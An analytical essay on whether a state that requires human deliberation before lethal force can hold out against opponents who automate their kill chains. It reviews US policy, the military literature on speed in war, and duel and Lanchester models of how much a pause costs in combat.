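# Can a state that requires human deliberation before lethal force hold out against opponents who automate faster?

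## What a deliberation requirement is and where it adds time

A deliberation requirement is a rule that a person must have time to judge, and must decide, before a weapon engages a target. Since the early 1980s, about 40 militaries have fielded weapons that can engage without that decision, according to Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office behind the current US policy, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. One example is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that a sailor can switch to automatic when too many missiles are coming in. Machine learning now lets software look for a much wider range of targets, including vehicles and people on the ground, and some legislators and campaigners want a rule that keeps human judgment in the decision to kill. Critics answer that a state with such a rule will lose to an opponent without one. How far they are right depends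 partly on how much time the rule adds and at what point in an engagement.

### One engagement, from detection to strike

North Korea keeps long-range artillery in bunkers and tunnels within range of Seoul. A crew brings its gun out, fires, and goes back under cover. Flick's *Winning The Counterland Battle By Enabling Sensor-to-shooter Automation* describes how American and South Korean forces try to hit the gun while it is exposed. Often they can detect nothing until a shell is in the air. A radar then picks up the shell, locates the firing position and sends the coordinates to the US Army's artillery network. If a friendly battery is within range, its shells land a few minutes later. If none is, soldiers send the coordinates to a higher headquarters, which relays them to the air force's controllers, who pass them to the nearest free aircraft. That relay regularly takes more than 20 minutes,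 which is longer than even the most generous estimate of the time available.

The US Air Force divides this sequence, the kill chain, into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Human approval comes at the end of the fourth step, when someone with authority to fire looks at the position, considers who else might be there, and decides whether to give the order. If they do, the gun fires, and the shell takes about 75 seconds to travel 25 kilometres.

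Flick does not time the approval separately; it sits somewhere inside the few minutes. But the article does show that handling messages takes up much of a slow kill chain. Analysts regularly take dozens of minutes to turn raw sensor data into a report that a pilot can use, and in Air Force Weapons School exercises about 30% of those reports contained some error by the time they reached the aircraft. In 2021 a working group cut 30 minutes from one particularly difficult kill chain by automating the reports and the translation between Army and Air Force message formats. The software moved target data but did not make the decision to fire, so a state with a deliberation requirement can save the same 30 minutes, which is enough time for many pauses to deliberate.

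Once both sides have made that saving, however, the person accounts for a larger share of the time that remains. Sensing has already sped up. According to CEPA, a research institute on European security, from early 2023 Russia flew so many drones in Ukraine that several often watched the same Ukrainian forces at once and fed separate but linked targeting circuits. Transmission can get faster too. General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, said that experiments had cut the time from detection by satellite or drone to artillery fire to less than 20 seconds, Breaking Defense reported. Those experiments came before the Army's first Project Convergence exercise, so they show what was already possible some years ago, though not in combat.

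The table adds two pauses to each of these chains: the five seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, wants as a legal minimum, and one minute. It counts "a few minutes" as three minutes and adds 75 seconds of flight to the Army's experimental chain.

| Kill chain | Time from detection to impact | A 5-second pause adds | A 60-second pause adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar to guns in range (Flick) | about 3 minutes | 3% | 33% |
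| Radar to aircraft, relayed by hand (Flick) | 20 minutes or more | 0.4% at most | 5% at most |
| Experimental chain (Breaking Defense) plus shell flight | about 95 seconds | 5% | 63% |

These are worst cases because they assume that everything else stops while the officer thinks. A gun crew can load and aim while the officer checks the target, then hold fire until the officer approves. If the check takes *d* seconds and the crew needs *p* seconds to prepare anyway, the requirement adds *d* − *p* seconds, or nothing when *d* is smaller than *p*.

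A weapon's flight can also give a person time to deliberate, but only if someone can still call the weapon off. The decision window is the time between a system's recommendation and the last moment when a person can change the outcome. It closes when the gun fires for an artillery shell, and at launch for the radar-hunting missiles that Horowitz described to Schneider, which nobody supervises or controls after they leave the aircraft. A drone with a working data link can keep the window open almost until impact, so an officer who approves the launch early can keep deliberating during the flight.

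### In, on and out of the loop

Specialists classify weapons by how much control a person has over an engagement. With a human in the loop, the weapon waits for a person's approval. With a human on the loop, it proceeds on its own unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. In the Korean case, an officer who must order each fire mission is in the loop. The officer would be on the loop if the guns fired on the radar's coordinates unless the officer stopped them, and out of the loop if they fired before anyone could react, even if the console had a stop button.

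Whether a person is "on" or "out of" the loop depends on timing as well as on the system's design. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which takes these categories from Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre, treats the time between a system's failure and a person's correction as the critical variable.

Official terms only partly match this scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" with human-supervised autonomous ones and "out of the loop" with full autonomy. But the definitions in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, class supervised weapons as autonomous too. They also allow the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon to select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank in general.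 One approval can therefore cover many strikes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and much of the disagreement over speed comes from people having different weapons in mind.

### Three kinds of requirement

Politicians and campaigners use "keeping a human in the loop" for rules that cost very different amounts of time.

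A per-target approval rule requires a person to approve each engagement before it happens. It sets no minimum time, and one click can satisfy it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* illustrates this weakness with a fictional officer on a destroyer, whose screen recommends a strike on an approaching boat with 94% confidence. The officer has time to read the number but not to check what it is based on, and approves the strike anyway, which the system logs as an approval.

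A minimum decision window bars a weapon from engaging until a set time has passed since the recommendation. This guarantees the operator time to deliberate, but not that they will use it. Even the window's advocates at Americans for Responsible Innovation call time necessary but insufficient, since operators also need training, a display that shows the basis for the recommendation, and superiors who expect them to question it.

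A general duty to exercise human judgment does not specify when the decision must be made or how long it must take. A commander might fulfill it hours ahead by choosing the weapon, area, period and kind of target, so the duty may add no time to the engagement itself. A deliberation requirement in the full sense needs both approval and a window, and the argument about speed is strongest against that combination.

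The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It gives the armed forces a general duty to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. It explains that human judgment means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level of judgment for every context.

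The text does not require anyone to approve each shot. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding, though some defensive systems are exempt. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review for urgent military need. The waiver does not remove the general duty, but that duty is loose enough that few commanders would need it waived.

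Horowitz made the same distinction to Schneider, saying that the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, while the law of war and separate Pentagon policy govern a person's role in any particular use of force. Critics see a gap there. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the reissue a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities in the 2012 version. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that an operator who only scans a recommendation can satisfy the directive at machine speed, and so can a system that fires without human approval.

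Congress may make the present duty more definite. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Under the bill's definition, weapons would have to allow for human supervision, include means of stopping an engagement, and keep records of how they selected targets. But a human on the loop would seem to satisfy these requirements, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons.

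### Why anyone wants the delay

The legal reason for requiring deliberation is that the law of war obliges commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians and to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage. Human Rights Watch regards human judgment as essential to both. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives a soldier's perspective, in which a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. The soldier has to read intent from context, which Ramos thinks software cannot do in close combat on the ground. Ramos is readier to accept autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open sea, where there is less to misidentify.

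Ramos's own experience is awkward evidence for this. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a US Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, snipers with high-power scopes and a machine-gun team all placed the enemy at the same location. Ramos gave permission to fire, but the location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos made this mistake despite having good information and elite troops, and concedes that software able to flag contradictions between the reports might have helped. The case supports giving humans better information at least as strongly as it supports giving them a veto.

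It is better evidence on responsibility, because Ramos told the commander at once that the decision had been Ramos's own, and nobody had to work out whom to ask. But as Horowitz answered Schneider, a commander also chooses to launch an autonomous weapon, and the law holds that commander to account. If so, responsibility requires a human decision somewhere, but not necessarily before each shot. The argument for requiring one before each shot would be that a commander who released a weapon hours earlier, over a wide area, could not have foreseen the particular death well enough to answer for it.

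The remaining reason concerns the people who do the killing. Someone who must decide on each target has to keep in mind that it may be a person, whereas software, as Ramos puts it, compares arrays of pixels with learned patterns. Schneider says the moral weight of killing the wrong person is one of the few things that still slow armed forces down. Neither measures the effect. Horowitz is unpersuaded by the ethical objection in general. If a weapon hits its intended target more reliably than an exhausted 18-year-old, and somebody remains accountable for using it, Horowitz would call it the better weapon.

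### Three ways to survive

People who ask whether a deliberation requirement can survive against faster opponents may mean any of three things: whether a state that keeps the requirement can still win the engagements it needs to win, whether the requirement will avoid repeal, or whether it will still make people judge before they fire in practice.

On the invented destroyer, the approval rule is in force and the ship may well win its fight, yet nobody has judged anything. A state could also take its rule seriously and lose its guns because of it. Directive 3000.09 has lasted since 2012, but that is little evidence of whether a force can deliberate in combat without being defeated, since a commander can comply with the directive and never pause before a shot.

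Critics tend to argue that the slower side will lose engagements and its government will then drop the deliberation rule. Under the same pressure, a government could also keep the rule but let its officers stop deliberating, which would be much harder for an outsider to notice. Repeal is public, and US law now requires the Pentagon to tell Congress of any waiver under the directive, according to the Congressional Research Service. To find out whether officers follow a rule in practice, an inspector would need to know how long operators look at a recommendation and how often they reject one.

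## The argument that the slower side loses

Critics who expect a deliberation requirement to fail seldom set out their whole argument. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The side that acts first in an engagement gains a decisive edge.
2. Once software does the rest of the work in a kill chain, human approval is the step that limits its speed.
3. Some opponent will remove that step.
4. Lost engagements add up to lost wars.
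5. So a state that keeps the requirement unilaterally, without any promise that its opponents will do the same, will either lose its wars or drop the requirement.

Military writers have developed this argument since the 1970s, each contributing only part of it, and several held narrower views than the full argument requires.

### Why speed should matter

The premise that acting first is decisive owes most to John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who described combat as a repeating loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the "OODA loop"). A pilot who completes the loop faster changes the situation while the opponent is still reacting to the previous one, so the opponent's response is out of date. French and Lindsay observe that Boyd's model encourages the belief that quick decisions win engagements. They also report his critics' objection that the model fits certain tactical settings,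 such as air-to-air combat, but applies poorly to urban combat.

Johnson (2022) points out that Boyd emphasized speed but also "orient", the step in which people use perception, emotion and rules of thumb to make sense of what they have seen. A weapon that rushes this step and gets it wrong will finish the loop first but shoot at the wrong thing. Boyd's model therefore supports the premise only when the faster side is also roughly right about what it has seen.

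In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), Thomas Adams, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, presented the human as a bottleneck. He argued that war was leaving "human space", the battlefield that people can perceive with their own senses. *Bush Sees Long Future For Autonomous Weapons* (Mann, 2001) reported that Adams expected the next generation of weapons to be too fast, too small and too numerous for anyone to direct. Adams also thought the difference between a machine that assists with an attack decision and one that makes it was only "a matter of programming".

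Adams said this was not a remote prospect, and pointed to a Senate committee that wanted a third of US ground combat vehicles to be uncrewed within 15 years. The Army came nowhere near that goal, but the bottleneck argument does not depend on when automation arrives. Suppose the automated steps of a kill chain take *a* seconds and a person adds *h* seconds. The side that requires a person then takes (*a* + *h*)/*a* times as long as the side that doesn't. If *a* is 60 and *h* is 5, it takes 1.08 times as long. If engineers on both sides cut *a* to 1, the same five seconds make it take six times as long.

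*The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, relies on this ratio when it says that orders of magnitude separate the two tempos and that the gap is growing. The ratio does grow, but the gap in seconds is still *h*. Whether five seconds matter depends on what else happens during them, which the ratio doesn't measure. The ratio does show that once *a* is small, the slower side can gain almost nothing more from better software.

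The Cipher Brief's contributor takes the best numbers from computer security. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, and the tracker's projection for 2028 is one minute. A defender who has a person review every patch could lose badly at that speed. The contributor concedes that lethal force is the harder case, mainly because lives are at stake. Flight time also weakens the comparison, because an attack on software reaches its target almost as soon as someone launches it, whereas a shell or a missile has to fly there.

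### The opponent who removes the human

In 2016 two senior Pentagon officials disagreed publicly over how much the United States had to fear from opponents who let weapons make their own decisions. In March, Robert Work, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, said that the US would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, and would let machines make decisions only where humans could not react fast enough, such as in cyber or electronic warfare. Work added, in remarks reported by the NZ Herald, that authoritarian governments might choose differently because weapons that act alone keep the power to act in the hands of a few leaders. That would give those governments a reason to remove human approval even if doing so saved no time.

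In May, Work asked an audience at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, what the US should do if its competitors' "Terminators" turned out to make decisions faster than people working with machines, "even if they're bad". If a side can win with bad decisions by making them first, showing that people decide better does not defend the deliberation requirement.

Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, was more pessimistic than Work. He described an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed at the source automatically, then waited for someone to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back," Kendall said, according to Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016). He thought others would take that step and that the US would have a "fundamental disadvantage" if it did not. Work believed that for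 the near future humans with machines would make better decisions than machines alone. Kendall agreed that this might be true but did not know for how long.

Kendall also said that opponents who worry less about killing civilians can decide faster. This advantage has little to do with automation. An officer who needs less certainty before firing is faster with or without software, and software that must meet a strict standard of identification may take longer to identify a target. A state could therefore abolish human approval and still be slower than an opponent that takes less care to avoid killing civilians.

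People predict that particular opponents will remove the human with more confidence than the evidence supports. Some of the evidence comes from Chinese military writing on a battlefield "singularity", when the pace of combat outruns human decisions. Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College wrote in 2016 about AI changing the rules of war, and Elsa Kania, an American analyst, brought such work to English-speaking readers in a 2017 report called *Battlefield Singularity*. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) cites both and describes the singularity as a hypothesis held by some Chinese scholars. These writings show that Chinese officers have thought about such a war, but not that China plans to take people out of the kill chain.

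The American counterpart is "hyperwar", a term that John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, a technology executive, introduced in 2017. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine waged future of conflict* (2017) describes their scenarios, in which unmanned swarms manoeuvre, find weak points and attack without waiting for a person. In an extract in the magazine FORCE, Allen and Husain define hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from Boyd's loop.

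Allen and Husain have also defined hyperwar more loosely. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power* (2018), they attribute its speed almost equally to AI analysis of intelligence and AI support for commanders' decisions, and they allow that people may still control some of the weapons. A state that requires deliberation could fight that kind of hyperwar, gaining all the speed of faster analysis and losing only the speed that comes from skipping approval. Both men also had ties to the AI industry, as Husain ran SparkCognition, a company that sells AI, and Allen sat on its board.

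Their more useful point is that a state could have many opponents with autonomous weapons, since they expect small rich countries and insurgents to field them as well as large powers. If a state has ten potential opponents, each with an independent 10% chance of removing human approval, the chance that at least one does so is about 65%. But the state suffers only if it fights that opponent and the opponent's weapons are good enough to make use of the time they save.

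### From a lost engagement to a lost war

*Letting Go of the Loop* (Heins 2018) comes closest to the full argument. John Heins, a US Air Force major who wrote the paper at the Naval War College, begins with an 1893 battle in what is now Zimbabwe, where 300 police under British command used five machine guns to hold off thousands of Matabele fighters. The New York Times reported 2,000 Matabele and five British dead. Heins later argues that an adversary may automate killing to act before the US can react, and that the US would then have "no choice" but to automate too, or it would risk losing the engagement.

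A government that risks losing an engagement can still choose to require deliberation, unless the engagement matters a great deal or there are many others like it. The argument therefore depends on the premise that lost engagements add up to lost wars, which Heins supports mostly with the example of machine guns used against the Matabele. The comparison is poor because the Matabele had no machine guns, whereas a state that requires deliberation can have the same weapons as its opponent and fire them some seconds later. A machine gun also helps its owner in nearly every exchange of fire, while a head start of a few seconds decides only some of them.

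Heins's case is stronger for the mass use of cheap drones. In January 2018, thirteen drones carrying explosives attacked two Russian bases in Syria, and three of them exploded on the ground. Heins calculates that at the same rate, 1,300 drones would have produced 300 explosions, and the Russian defences would almost certainly have failed to stop the whole swarm. This is a saturation attack, which uses more weapons at once than the defender can handle one by one, and a defender who must approve every shot is at a serious disadvantage. But the attacker in this example does not need an automated kill chain, because a person can choose an airbase as the target days in advance and still overwhelm it, so the time pressure falls on the defence.

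Much of what decides a war happens slowly. Even a contributor to The Cipher Brief who thinks human review will sometimes guarantee defeat wants people to keep making most decisions in planning, intelligence analysis and logistics. To establish that losing engagements leads to losing the war, a critic of human review would have to show that campaigns depend on the engagements decided in seconds.

### A narrower and stronger case

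T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine colonel, makes a more careful argument in an article for The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website. He considers "time-critical" engagements, such as several missiles arriving at once, some of them faster than sound. An operator in the loop slows the defence even if they accept every recommendation without question. An operator on the loop can let the weapon run at full speed, but will often notice a mistake too late to stop it.

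Hammes would have people deliberate before they switch a weapon on, when they set the parameters that define a target and choose where and when the weapon operates. Hammes calls this "human-starts-the-loop" and points out that armed forces have relied on it for decades. In 1979 the US fielded the Captor mine, a torpedo anchored to the seabed that launches itself when its sensors confirm a designated kind of target. Crews of ships with the Aegis air-defence system set its parameters before they deploy, and would choose different ones for the crowded Persian Gulf than for the open Pacific. Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to adopt a similar view, that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, assign their missions, and decide when and where to use them.

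A commander who starts the loop in this way could satisfy a general duty to exercise human judgment but would break a rule requiring human approval of each target. Hammes still calls a human in the loop "the only acceptable system" for drone strikes and other operations in which people have minutes or hours to decide.

The Cipher Brief's contributor sees a problem with using very quick approvals to keep the requirement in time-critical engagements. If the reviewer redoes the software's analysis, the state loses much of the software's benefit, and if the reviewer does not, the review slows the state down for little or no gain in safety. The contributor does admit that a rough check can catch errors no person would make. The value of a pause therefore depends on how many such errors there are and how many of them an operator can spot in the time available.

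The case for requiring human deliberation would weaken further if machines made better decisions as well as faster ones. Gerras and Hill, who teach at the US Army War College, opened a three-part series for its journal War Room in 2024 by predicting that military AI would surpass even the most experienced human commanders. In the second part, they ask whether an AI that gives priority to minimizing human risk might decide more compassionately than a leader advised by AI. War Room promoted their podcast on the series with the line "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose". If they are right about the quality of the decisions, pausing for human deliberation would lead to deaths without preventing any. But they are predicting how AI will perform in command generally, and an AI that plans a campaign well may still be bad at distinguishing combatants from civilians.

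There is also a moral argument for speed. A state that sends soldiers into danger, sometimes giving them little choice, owes them whatever protection it can reasonably provide. If a pause lets the enemy shoot first, soldiers die for a principle their government chose. Philosophers say leaders have "dirty hands" when they do wrong to prevent something worse and remain responsible for it. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that a commander may also dirty their hands by refusing AI that could reasonably reduce harm to civilians or protect friendly forces. Kendall asked more bluntly why the US still sends people with rifles down trails to find the enemy.

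This argument has force, but the duty to soldiers also includes accuracy. The two Rangers whom Ramos's platoon wounded in Afghanistan needed an officer who had a more accurate understanding of the situation, not a faster order to fire. Armies also routinely ask soldiers to accept some extra risk to spare civilians. Patrick Murphy, then the US Army's second-ranking civilian, replied to Kendall that American soldiers protect people, that their enemies do not share this value, and that the Army would not compromise on it. So a state may impose the risk of a pause on its soldiers if the pause protects somebody. The hardest pause to defend is one that is long enough to get soldiers killed but too short for the operator to notice that anything is wrong.

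### Losing engagements and losing the requirement

The premises can support a weak conclusion, that a state with a deliberation requirement will lose some engagements it would otherwise have won, or a strong one, that no unilateral requirement can last. People often argue for the weak conclusion and then speak as if they had shown the strong one.

Suppose a few seconds decide the outcome in 2% of a war's 1,000 engagements, and the pause for deliberation turns half of those from wins into losses. The state then loses ten engagements because of the requirement. The government would probably keep the requirement if these were clashes between patrols, but probably not if each loss were a sunk warship, and it might not have time to debate the change. The percentage alone is therefore very weak evidence of whether the requirement would survive. The strong conclusion also has to hold for every version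 of the requirement, including one that exempts only the 20 engagements in which seconds count.

Few of the writers above go that far. Hammes would keep human approval wherever there is time for it. The Cipher Brief's contributor writes that full human control against an opponent operating at machine speed guarantees defeat, but dismisses full autonomy as equally unserious. After Kendall's speech, a Pentagon spokesman said Kendall had never suggested a change in US policy. RAND's *Killer Robots* (2016) describes a debate in which the US seems bound either to lose to a fully autonomous enemy or to give up its principles. It finds some truth on both sides, but adds that American leaders can neither dismiss the ethical concerns nor give up the technological advantage.

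Hammes offers one argument for the strong conclusion, which is that states adopt weapons that are practical, affordable and useful to them. Even a papal bull could not stop the crossbow. But Hammes makes an exception for some weapons of mass destruction, so the pattern does not always hold. The crossbow example also shows how a weapon spreads, not how a way of using it spreads. A state can buy the same drones as its opponent and still require someone to approve each strike.

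Kendall's complaint is some evidence against the strong conclusion. He assumes that the US already takes care to avoid harming civilians, that this care slows its decisions, and that the US has kept it up against enemies who do not take the same care. In Iraq and Afghanistan, however, those enemies were much weaker and could seldom turn a short delay into a serious defeat, so a war against an equal would be a harder test.

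### An arms race in speed

Scharre thinks the pressure to automate is real but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Heins. Scharre first argues that military AI is not an arms race in the usual sense. Scholars usually reserve the term for abnormal growth in military spending, by one definition more than 10% a year. Bloomberg Government put US defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget.

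But Scharre does see what might be called an "arms race in speed", in the biological sense of predators and prey evolving against each other without either getting ahead. One state automates to react faster, so its rival feels less safe and automates too. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, because a state's efforts to protect itself make other states less secure. The two states' relative position stays the same, but both have less control over their own forces and face a greater risk of what *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) calls a "flash war", which escalates before anyone can stop it.

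Scharre's example is the stock market. Trading firms automated to beat one another by milliseconds, which led to sudden crashes that none of them wanted. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too fast. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on any similar safeguard themselves.

Heins and Scharre can both be right because they compare different situations. Heins would rather nobody paused than only the US did, while Scharre would rather everyone paused than nobody did. A government could hold both preferences, in which case it would automate if it expected its rival to, and regret having to.

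Their advice differs accordingly. Heins wants commanders to learn to let go of control. Scharre wants states to test their weapons thoroughly, keep effective human control over combat operations, press their rivals to do the same, and stop talking about an AI arms race because it encourages others to cut corners. Scharre also notes that armed forces have their own reasons to want weapons they can trust and control, which makes it less certain that an opponent will remove the human. But Scharre does not ask the US to hold back alone, and compares doing so to unilateral disarmament. The arms race in speed is a reason to want both sides to require deliberation, but it gives little reassurance to a state that does so alone.

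### Which premise each reply attacks

Defenders of the requirement have several replies, which the table compares, and each needs different evidence. One reply is that the slower side can exploit weaknesses in its opponent's automation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) predicts that adversaries will corrupt the data that targeting software depends on, feed the software misleading inputs, interfere with its signals and change their own behaviour to fool it. If that works, the side that fires first may often fire at the wrong target, which would make firing first less of an advantage.

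| Reply | What it attacks | What its defenders have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds decide only some engagements | Premise 1: acting first gives a decisive edge | In most engagements, the side that fires a little later does about as well |
| Other delays are longer than the pause | Premise 2: human approval limits speed | Flight, movement or preparation takes up most of the time, even after automation |
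| Fast systems make exploitable errors | Premise 1: acting first gives a decisive edge | The errors cost the faster side more than it gains from its lead |
| Restraint can be mutual | Premise 3: some opponent will remove human approval | Opponents gain from keeping the same limit, and can tell whether others keep it |
| Defence can be exempt while attack waits | Premise 4: lost engagements add up to lost wars | The losses that would decide a war are mainly defensive, and officers can tell defence from attack |
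| The rule can survive as a formality | The conclusion: the state loses or drops the rule | Officers can comply on paper without deliberating |

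## How much a delay costs in a duel and in a battle

A five-second pause adds about 5% to a kill chain that takes 95 seconds, but a commander cannot tell from that percentage how many fights would be lost because of the pause. Analysts have had a method to work this out since the 1950s. Clinton Ancker joined the US Army's Operations Research Office in 1955, when colleagues there were comparing weapons by playing out one-against-one duels by hand. He and Trevor Williams published the general mathematics in *Stochastic Duels* (1963), where "stochastic" means that chance decides who hits first.

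The duel below is about the simplest of this family. It is an illustration, not a forecast, because real opponents don't hit each other at such regular rates. But it shows what determines how much a pause hurts the side that takes it.

### A duel in which one side has to wait

Suppose two sides see each other at the same moment. Side B can fire immediately, but side A requires human deliberation and must first wait *d* seconds, counting only the time that the requirement adds. Once A may fire, it destroys B at an average rate of *a* per second, while B destroys A at a rate of *b*. Each rate is the number of shots per second multiplied by the chance that a shot kills. A gun that fires every five seconds and kills with one shot in four has a rate of 1/20, so a kill takes 20 seconds on average.

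A has to survive the wait before anything else matters. The chance that B fails to hit for *d* seconds is e^(−*bd*), where e is about 2.718. If A is still there, the two sides are in an ordinary race, which A wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). Multiplying the two gives:

A's chance of winning = e^(−*bd*) × *a*/(*a* + *b*)

*The Status of Developments in the Theory of Stochastic Duels* (Ancker, 1966) gives the same formula for the time A's projectiles spend in the air, so in the model a second of flight puts A at the same disadvantage as a second of thought. Ancker remarks that the effect "can obviously be serious".

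In the table, both sides have equally good weapons, so A would win half the time without a pause. The pauses are five seconds and one minute.

| Average time to a kill | A wins after a 5-second pause | A wins after a 60-second pause | Longest pause that a faster weapon could make up for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 4% | almost never | 1.4 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 39% | 2.5% | 14 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 49.6% | 45% | 6.9 minutes |

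The same five-second delay lowers A's chance of winning by 46 percentage points in the fastest duel and by less than half a point in the slowest. Whether five seconds is too long therefore depends on how quickly the opponent kills.

The last column shows the most that A could gain from a better gun. However large *a* becomes, *a*/(*a* + *b*) never exceeds 1, so A's chance of winning never exceeds e^(−*bd*). That limit drops below one half once *d* is greater than ln 2 / *b*, or about 69% of the average time that B needs for a kill. With a longer delay, A would be more likely to lose even with a weapon that killed instantly, because more than half the time B would destroy A before A could use it.

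If the delay is below the limit, a faster weapon can restore even odds, but the rate A needs rises steeply with the delay. It must be 1/(2e^(−*bd*) − 1) times B's. In the 20-second duel, that is 1.8 times for a five-second pause, 4.7 times for ten seconds and about 10 times for twelve.

People take longer over some decisions than others, and this variation raises A's chance of winning if the average delay is the same. In *Theory of Stochastic Duels*, Ancker (1978) analyzes a duel in which B's head start varies at random, with many short head starts and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). If the average is *c* seconds, A's chance of winning is multiplied by 1/(1 + *bc*). With an average of five seconds, A wins 14% of the 2-second duels, compared with 4% when the head start is always five seconds. In the 20-second duel, the difference is about one percentage point.

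A gains because it wins many of the duels in which its officer decides within a second. A minimum decision window rules out those quick decisions. So A should lose fewer duels under a rule that only requires approval than under a fixed window with the same average delay, at least against a fast opponent. However, an officer who decides within a second may not really be deliberating.

### Seeing first, and shells already in the air

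Suppose A detects B *h* seconds before B detects A. A can spend those seconds deliberating, so its effective delay falls from *d* to *d* − *h*. If *h* equals *d*, the duel is even again. If *h* is larger, A shoots first despite the deliberation requirement. With ten seconds' warning and a five-second pause, A wins 61% of the 20-second duels.

Earlier detection also works when A's delay exceeds the ln 2 / *b* limit, where a better gun does not. But the extra seconds help only if A can use them to judge the target. If an officer sees a dot on a screen ten seconds early but can't tell what it is until it comes close, the earlier warning gives the officer no extra time to deliberate.

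So far we have assumed that B's shots land the moment B fires them. Ancker's version of the duel adds flight time, so both sides can die, because a shell already in the air will land even if its crew is dead. In a duel between two artillery crews whose shells fly for 75 seconds, where each crew needs 20 seconds on average to fire a shot that will kill, each has only a 1.2% chance of destroying the other and escaping unharmed if neither pauses. In nearly all the remaining duels, both die. If A pauses for five seconds, B's chance of destroying A and escaping unharmed rises to 1.5%.

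A's pause now has almost no effect on who wins, because almost no duel has a winner. The calculation leaves out that real crews would try to move before the shells arrived. Still, when A's pause is shorter than the flight time of the enemy's weapon, A can usually fire back, though this may not save it.

### Many against many

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published the best-known mathematics of larger battles in 1916. Let *A* and *B* now stand for the number of units on each side, each of them destroying enemy units at the rates *a* and *b*. If everyone can fire at everyone, then:

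d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle. If this quantity is positive, A will have units left when B has none. Under this result, known as Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to destroy.

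Deliberation lowers the rate at which a unit destroys targets. That rate is one divided by the average time it takes to kill one target, a relation that Taylor (1980) treats as a general principle in *Lanchester-Type Models of Warfare*. If a kill takes *k* seconds and A's units must also deliberate for *d* seconds over every target, then B's rate *b* is 1/*k* but A's rate *a* is only 1/(*k* + *d*). A needs √((*k* + *d*)/*k*) times as many units as B for an even battle.

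The square law assumes that all units can shoot at once. Ancker reports that Williams's analysis leads to Lanchester's linear law if only one unit from each side can fight at a time, as when two columns meet head-on in a narrow pass. A side's strength is then proportional to its numbers rather than their square, so A has to outnumber its opponent by the full ratio, not just its square root.

| Time per kill, without and with a 5-second pause | Extra units A needs if all can fire | Extra units A needs if one pair fights at a time |
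|---|---|---|
| 2 and 7 seconds | 87% | 250% |
| 20 and 25 seconds | 12% | 25% |
| 600 and 605 seconds | 0.4% | 0.8% |

An army could plausibly field 12% more units, and might field 87% more if they were cheap drones. That looks much more hopeful than the duel, where no weapon could have saved A in the fastest case.

The square law exaggerates this improvement, though, because it spreads A's pauses evenly over the battle, as if some of A's units were always firing while others deliberated. That is reasonable for a running fight in which units meet new targets at scattered times. If the battle opens all at once, none of A's units can fire for the first five seconds. When a kill takes 20 seconds, A loses one unit in that time for every four that B has, so it needs at least 25% more units than B rather than 12%. When a kill takes 2 seconds, A needs at least three and a half times as many units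 as B to have enough left when it may fire.

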